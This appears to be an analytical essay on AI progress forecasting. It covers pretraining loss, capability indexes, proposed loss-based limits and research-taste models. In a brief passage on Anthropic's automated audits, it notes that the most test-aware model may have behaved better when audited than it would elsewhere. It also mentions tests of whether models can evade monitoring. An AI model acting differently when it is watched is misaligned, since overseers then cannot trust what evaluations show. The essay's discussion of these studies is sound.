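The last row of the table differs from the others and is less certain. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, and by November Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. Lower loss seems to account for about half of this gain. Reinforcement learning therefore produced most of the gain in some recent steps, but not in all of them.

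OpenAI's later models show that the rate isn't constant. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761, which should have added 50 index points at 0.36 points per 0.001. The index rose by only 27. Even if reinforcement learning contributed nothing to that rise, each 0.001 fall in loss added only 0.19 points. Perhaps GPT-4.5 also had better later training than GPT-4o, which would make the 0.36 estimate too high, or perhaps a given fall in loss adds fewer index points at lower losses.

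### What the remainder consists of

Kaplan attributes the gains at equal loss to large-scale reinforcement learning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also credits it with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But these gains include everything that changes a score without changing the base model's loss, such as the extra compute a reasoning model spends on each answer. If a developer lets the same trained model think for longer and it solves more problems, the extra success required no additional training.

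Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes why these causes are hard to separate. Over the same few months, developers increased both reinforcement learning and the compute used to produce answers, and had models write out their reasoning. The index pairs don't show how much of the 21 points came from each change. A clean division may not be possible, because models learn to make good use of long reasoning partly through reinforcement learning. Each increases the other's effect, as capability and steepness do in the earlier worked example.

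The gains also varied by task. Epoch AI found an acceleration on other measures but none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such tight limits. A developer can apparently raise a model's score on a broad index by many points while some skills keep improving only at their old rate.

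### Conversion or capability

Whether the remainder counts as capability or conversion depends on the capability score, as in the earlier example of two models with the same pretraining. Suppose GPT-4o succeeds on some task 20% of the time, and each index point adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success. o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, which would raise the success rate to 69%.

| Capability score used | Success before | After the capability gain alone | After all changes |
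|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 20% | 21% | 69% |
| Capability index | 20% | 69% | 69% |

In the first row, the curve relating loss to task success has moved, so the same loss now corresponds to much higher success. In the second, the curve relating the index to task success hasn't changed, and o3 is just further along it.

Pachocki and Kaplan describe reinforcement learning in ways that fit these two accounts. Pachocki writes about eliciting latent capabilities, which suggests that the base model already had the ability and later training made it usable. Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which sounds more like adding an ability.

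A useful experiment would give the same reinforcement learning to a weak base model and a strong one. If later training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, the strong model should gain much more, and the weak one should improve only modestly however much reinforcement learning it gets. The published pairs can't test this because they don't include scores for the same models before and after reinforcement learning. The WeirdML result is some evidence for conversion, since a general increase in ability should have raised scores on that test too. However, the test's limits on attempts and tools may have kept models from using abilities they had gained.

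The choice matters in practice because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out in its account of Kaplan's reply.

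Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, either by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by training partly on a different objective. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company could lower an index score only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results. A developer under a loss limit therefore has a reason to move improvement out of what the limit counts as capability and into conversion.

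Kaplan's third concern is that a limit would push companies towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere. If Kaplan is right, two models with the same index score could carry different risks depending on whether the score came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. That would be a reason to track both loss and the index. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning alongside capability indexes and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

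### The faster fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased November model, which had a log-perplexity of 0.732.

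The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. According to thezvi, who doubts this, OpenAI admits that it used little test text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the older figures. If the new tokens are 5% longer on average, the same file contains fewer of them, and a model that predicts the file equally well has a higher loss per token. GPT-3.5's 0.99 would become about 1.04 in the new units, and the decline before 2026 would be steeper than it looks. The tokenizer change could therefore make the acceleration smaller than sevenfold, but it couldn't produce a sudden fall two years later.

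The use of code as the test text is a more serious concern. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test could fall much faster than their loss on other text. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

The ECI also gives some support to Ord's worry. 机器之心 reports that METR estimated a fourfold to tenfold acceleration in the fall in loss but found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. If the ECI rose by 14 points a year both before and after February 2026, each 0.01 fall in loss went with a gain of 6.4 points before that date and only 0.9 afterwards. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps, which would suggest the opposite trend.

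There are possible explanations for this drop other than an artefact. The earlier ratio of 6.4 didn't measure the effect of lower loss, because most of the index growth in those years came from other sources. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The index may also misjudge the gaps between the newest models, because the curves for the hardest benchmarks are the least certain.

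Anthropic's record is some evidence that the acceleration is real. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November, about twice as fast. Anthropic measures loss on different text, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's codebase couldn't have caused Anthropic's acceleration. But that acceleration was only about twofold, so it doesn't confirm the sevenfold one at OpenAI.

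Even a real acceleration could have ordinary causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. If so, the slow decline before 2026 was the anomaly, and a line through the whole period would better show the long-run trend. Pachocki similarly gives most of the credit to long-term investments in research and compute. He gives automation a smaller role, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

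There is a similar dispute about the index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but that neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic's speedup, which METR attributes largely to AI's help with research, might therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI. That could explain part of the change in Anthropic's index, but not why its pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026. The rough split above, with about half of the gain since Fable 5 coming from lower loss, suggests that improvements in both pretraining and reinforcement learning contributed.

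### Why these records give no gain per tenfold compute

Neither company published each model's training compute alongside its loss. Anyone estimating the gain per tenfold increase in compute therefore has to infer compute from loss, which is very unreliable because the loss floor is unknown.

From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 27 points. In small controlled runs by Qin and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute removed about a third of the loss above the floor. Applying that figure to OpenAI's models gives the following results for three possible floors, all below the losses Pachocki expects models to reach.

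| Assumed floor | Share of the gap removed | Implied increase in effective compute | Index points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23% | 4-fold | 43 |
| 0.50 | 35% | 11-fold | 26 |
| 0.65 | 56% | 95-fold | 14 |

The same two losses and two scores are consistent with gains that differ by a factor of three. Even these figures refer to effective compute, because better data and algorithms also lower loss, as more operations do. The figures also include, as gains from compute, whatever reinforcement learning added to the index between the two models.

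Physical compute is an even worse guide to capability for Claude. Kaplan gives the same limit as McCandlish, less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 models. He thinks algorithmic progress has contributed so much that loss now reflects capability far better than total training compute does. A developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and synthetic data.

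An upper limit on training compute isn't enough to calculate the gain per tenfold increase. The index rose by about 39 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. If training compute grew tenfold between them, the gain per tenfold increase is 39 points, and if it grew threefold, the gain is over 80. If compute stayed the same, the gain is undefined, and if it fell, the gain is negative. None of these figures would isolate the effect of compute, because the methods changed too.

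The disclosure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and many of the most capable Claude models fall below that threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

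A company could supply the missing slope by publishing the compute and loss of several base models trained with the same methods, along with their index scores after the same later training. Developers that plan large models by first training a series of smaller ones already have much of this information. They generally keep it secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledges that even Anthropic's limited disclosure has a downside.

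## Forecasters' judgements: human skill levels per tenfold compute and what each level is worth

Nobody can measure the gain per tenfold increase in compute for models that don't exist yet, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Several measure capability on a scale of human skill. They estimate how far up that scale ten times more compute would move a model, and then how much more a person at the higher level achieves.

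Forecasters usually express skill levels in standard deviations. If skill in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two above is better than 98%. This scale is useful because people already have some idea what its levels are worth. A research manager has probably seen the difference between an average researcher and an excellent one, but may not know what ten points on a benchmark index would do for a project.

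### Redwood Research's estimate

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that once AI systems have fully automated AI research, each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) could provide three times as many copies of a model. Each copy could be 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled at a given profession. The extra copies and speed would amount to 3.75 times as much labour, and the extra skill would make each hour of it more valuable. Redwood warns that 1.2 sounds too precise and that its actual view is "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

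Part of the evidence comes from exams with known human results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a test for US college applicants, and by 1.9 on a school calculus exam. The gains on the law school admission test and the two parts of the GRE, a test for graduate school, were between 1.0 and 1.4, and the average across all the exams was 1.2. Redwood thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

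The figure is similar for OpenAI's early reasoning models. On programming contests and the AIME mathematics competition, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Redwood finds a similar ratio plausible for the earlier step. But Redwood interprets these as increases in reinforcement learning compute, which may have been a small part of the total. If reinforcement learning used 1% of o1's training compute, using ten times as much would have raised the total by only 9%. The gain per tenfold increase in total training compute could then be far more than one standard deviation.

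The other two comparisons give higher figures. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, with one standard deviation of brain volume (about 12%) corresponding to about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A brain ten times larger would be about 20 such steps up, which implies a gain of 6 standard deviations. Redwood's range is 2 to 6, partly because developers usually use ten times more compute to train a model only about three times larger, on more data. Redwood gives this comparison little weight. Brain size may not cause all of the IQ difference, since ageing, for instance, both shrinks brains and lowers IQ.

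AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with less than three times the compute, which is around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Redwood estimates 2 to 4 because comparing two points in a single run can overstate the rate of progress. The gain might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

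These sources differ by a factor of six, so the estimate of 1.2 depends mostly on Redwood's decision to trust the evidence from language models over the evidence from brains and board games. None of the evidence tests whether the same tenfold increase in compute could both produce a better model and run three times as many copies. The exam results show how much better a larger model was, but GPT-4 also cost more to run than GPT-3.5.

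### Rank order as an alternative

Redwood also considers a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model's rank in a profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best. Once the model is the best in the world, the next tenfold increase makes it as good as the best person from 20 Earths.

The two rules can give very different forecasts. The next table shows how a gain of 1.2 standard deviations changes a model's rank in a profession of 2 million people.

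| Starting level | Rank before | Rank after | Improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | 230,000 | 4-fold |
| 1 standard deviation above | 317,000 | 28,000 | 11-fold |
| 2 standard deviations above | 45,500 | 1,400 | 33-fold |
| 3 standard deviations above | 2,700 | 27 | 100-fold |

The rules predict the same progress for a model in about the top 7% of the profession. Above that level, the standard deviation rule predicts faster progress, and the difference keeps growing because a bell curve has few people at its far end.

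Redwood prefers standard deviations overall, but suspects that they overestimate the rate of progress near the top of the human range and that rank order is more accurate there. It thinks rank order underestimates the rate of progress beyond the best humans, and gives Go as an example. It estimates that the best Go program that could be trained with 10^25 FLOP would be three to eight tenfold increases in compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. It expects such a program to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

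At 20-fold per step, three steps are worth only 8,000 Earths, and it takes about seven to reach a billion. If steps are measured in standard deviations instead, three are worth about 100 billion Earths in a field of 2 million people. The Go example therefore favours standard deviations unless the true distance is near the top of Redwood's range. The figure of a billion Earths is a guess, because nobody can run the match to test it.

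### From skill to research output

Redwood estimated how skilled the models would be, but did not quantify what that skill is worth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes both steps, and is the most explicit version of the split that any forecaster has published. The group, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, built the model to forecast how AI systems will automate and speed up AI research. The model tracks coding separately from "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

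Taste rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. The model measures it in standard deviations above the median researcher at the company, again using parallel Earths for levels that no living person has reached. An exponential formula then converts taste into research output, meaning how much a company learns from a given number of experiments:

output = 3.7^(s / 3.1)

Here s is taste, measured in standard deviations. According to a reader's summary under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, a median researcher has an output of 1 and a researcher 3.1 standard deviations higher, at the 99.9th percentile, has an output of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies output by about 1.53.

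The post doesn't state how much taste a tenfold increase in compute adds, but this can be calculated from one of its footnotes. Judging by the formula in the footnote, 0.248 is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and 0.315 measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If so, ten times more effective compute multiplies output by 10^0.248, or 1.77, which corresponds to 1.35 standard deviations of taste.

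Suppose an AI system has the taste of a median researcher. Ten times more effective compute raises it by 1.35 standard deviations, which places it above 91% of researchers. If each standard deviation multiplies output by 1.53, its output rises to 1.77 times the starting level. A second tenfold increase takes it to 2.7 standard deviations above the median and 3.1 times the starting output. The capability gain is the same in both steps, but the conversion slope grows because each standard deviation multiplies an output that is already higher.

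The output gain from better taste has to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. At an exponent of 0.315, ten times more effective compute makes further progress 2.07 times as hard but raises output only 1.77-fold. Better taste alone therefore can't sustain the pace, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the forecasters' simulations, which vary all the uncertain numbers, each doubling instead takes less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity".

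### Where the numbers come from

The forecasters estimated the growth of taste from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. For the exponential conversion, they cite a survey with 12 responses, which suggested that a standard deviation near the top of the profession multiplies output by about as much as one in the middle, as the formula assumes. They recommend treating this result with great caution, and say that many of the model's other numbers are intuitive guesses.

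They revised both parts in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, where three of them give separate values. The update doesn't state the unit of the taste slope. Eli Lifland started from a slope of 2.1 in August. If the December model used that same slope and unit, the new values can be converted into gains per tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Estimate | Taste slope | Output of a top researcher (median = 1) | Standard deviations per tenfold | Output multiplier per tenfold |
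|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| Eli Lifland | 2.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The three forecasters agree quite closely, given how little data they have. However, if ideas still become harder to find at the December rate, better taste alone makes research speed up only if the multiplier is above 2.07. Below that, research slows down. Lifland's central values are just below 2.07 and the other two forecasters' are just above, so a disagreement of less than half a standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute determines which happens.

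### A direct test of research taste

Preliminary results from a new benchmark influenced Lifland's and Halstead's revisions. Jaffe and Sherburn later published the full results in *TasteVal* (2026). They gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. To separate taste from coding ability, they had each model only design experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coder implemented the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

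Taste is measured by how much computing time it saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The December conversion puts it about 2 standard deviations above the experts, but the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.5.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that their problems are representative of research at leading AI companies. They chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may overstate progress.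 But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, and a larger budget might have improved its results.

The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. Both findings can be true if results improve slowly with extra computing time. For example, if ten times more computing time raises a score by 10%, a model whose choices are good enough to score 10% higher than the expert in the same time could match the expert in about a tenth of the time. The value of better taste therefore depends on whether a company wants the same results sooner or better final results.

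TasteVal alone can't supply either half of the split. It tracks progress by release date, not by training compute, and it has about three experts per problem, too few to show how much more a researcher achieves for each standard deviation of skill. Testing a few dozen researchers on the same problems would give a much better estimate of this than 12 survey responses.

### Capability as the share of tasks automated

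*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress differently. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, weighted by the hours people would spend on them, and efficiency as the research output that AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute used to run it. Better work on the same task counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats an AI that does a task outstandingly as equivalent to one that does it adequately with less compute.

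For example, suppose AI chooses all of a company's experiments and does so as well as a median researcher would. A new model with ten times the effective compute would choose better ones, and the company would learn 1.77 times as much from each experiment.

| | Capability gain | What turns it into output |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | 1.35 standard deviations | 1.53 times the output per standard deviation |
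| Tadepalli | None, since AI already did this task | Efficiency rises 1.77-fold |

Now suppose the new model is no better than the old one at choosing experiments, but it can fix a kind of software bug that only people could fix before. Tadepalli would count this as a capability gain. In the AI Futures Model, it would count towards coding automation, and research taste would stay the same.

Tadepalli uses time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, to estimate how fast the automated share grows. For this calculation, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

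Combining this with Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that ten times more training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long implies that the human-only share would fall by about three-quarters. If people had to do 40% of the research before the increase, they would have to do about 10% after it. The 10% figure could be anywhere between 6% and 23%, given Tadepalli's range for the spread of task lengths.

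The assumption of a sharp cutoff is doubtful, because GPT-5 consistently passed some of METR's tasks close to its horizon and consistently failed others of similar length. The error may matter less for estimating the rate of automation than for listing which tasks AI has automated, if the hard tasks of each length become possible at a similar pace.

The value of automating a larger share of tasks depends on efficiency. Research tasks depend on one another, so abundant AI labour on some of them helps little while people are still struggling to finish the rest. The table shows the results of Tadepalli's formula for a company whose human researchers would produce an output of 1 on their own.

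| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 10 times the human labour | AI supplies 20 times the human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 20.1 |

Doubling efficiency doubles the AI labour. This adds about 20% to output when AI can do 60% of tasks, and more than 80% when it can do 90%. Tadepalli therefore concludes that AI research can keep accelerating on fixed hardware and staff only if both capability and efficiency grow fast enough. Both did so in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the slower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli doesn't regard the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

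Tadepalli acknowledges that this approach leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is the main way a fast explosion happens in the AI Futures Model. The definition of efficiency includes better taste, but the measurements barely capture it. They mostly track how much less compute AI needs to reach a fixed score, which can't show how far a model surpasses the best researchers. The approach also omits the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would slow research.

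### Limits of the human scale

The size of one standard deviation depends on which people are compared. Romero and colleagues point out that claims about human-level AI vary with the benchmark and the sample of people, and that many studies use small samples or convenience samples. Redwood has this problem too, because it estimates skill within professions partly from exams taken by a much broader population. If professionals differ from one another half as much as exam candidates do, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations among candidates is 2.4 among professionals. Research output would then rise 2.8-fold instead of 1.7-fold under the December conversion. Redwood agrees that its method is messy here, but thinks other errors matter more.

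Placing AI at a single level among humans also hides how uneven its skills are. People who are excellent at one part of a job tend to be good at the others, which isn't necessarily true of AI. Redwood expects that by the time AI matches top experts in a profession, it may be far beyond them at some subtasks. Romero and colleagues would therefore place a system on a separate human scale for each ability. That would describe AI more accurately, but a forecaster would need to know how much of each ability a job requires.

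Both forecasts also extend beyond any human data. Redwood's central guess is that AI companies would gain six tenfold increases in effective compute in the first year after full automation. AI systems that started close to the best human researchers would finish about 11 standard deviations above the median of their field. Human variation probably ends at 7 to 9. The December formula gives an output of about 100 at 11 standard deviations. If the benefits of extra skill stopped at 7, the output would be 19.

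The reader who summarised the AI Futures Model raised a similar doubt, asking whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median would really have 50 times better research ideas. One of the forecasters replied that the model includes limits that slow the growth of output at very high levels, and that the exponential is a good approximation only around the human range. These limits make the forecasts less extreme, but their height is another guess.

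Redwood suggests first looking for diminishing returns within the human range, by comparing good practitioners with the best. In AI research, the best scientists seem to achieve far more than the median scientist at a large company, so the benefits of extra skill probably don't stop right above the best human. They could still shrink sharply at slightly higher skill levels. In other professions, the best may already do the job about as well as anyone could, and a further 6 standard deviations of skill would add little.

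How much a capability gain is worth also depends on which outcome is measured. The August update fits a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index to revenue, and finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Within the Llama families, ten times more training compute added about 10 points. At that rate, the gain would multiply revenue by 4.6, compared with about 1.8 for research output in the December model. The forecasters warn that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers, so part of the revenue growth isn't due to capability.

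Even a forecast based on plenty of data can depend on one guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because a single parameter, which controls whether each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative treats coding and research taste as one skill and so needs fewer guesses, but it can't forecast what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. The AI Futures forecasters have since added two other ways to set the date, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo reports that all three methods gave him similar dates, though he chose the inputs to each himself.
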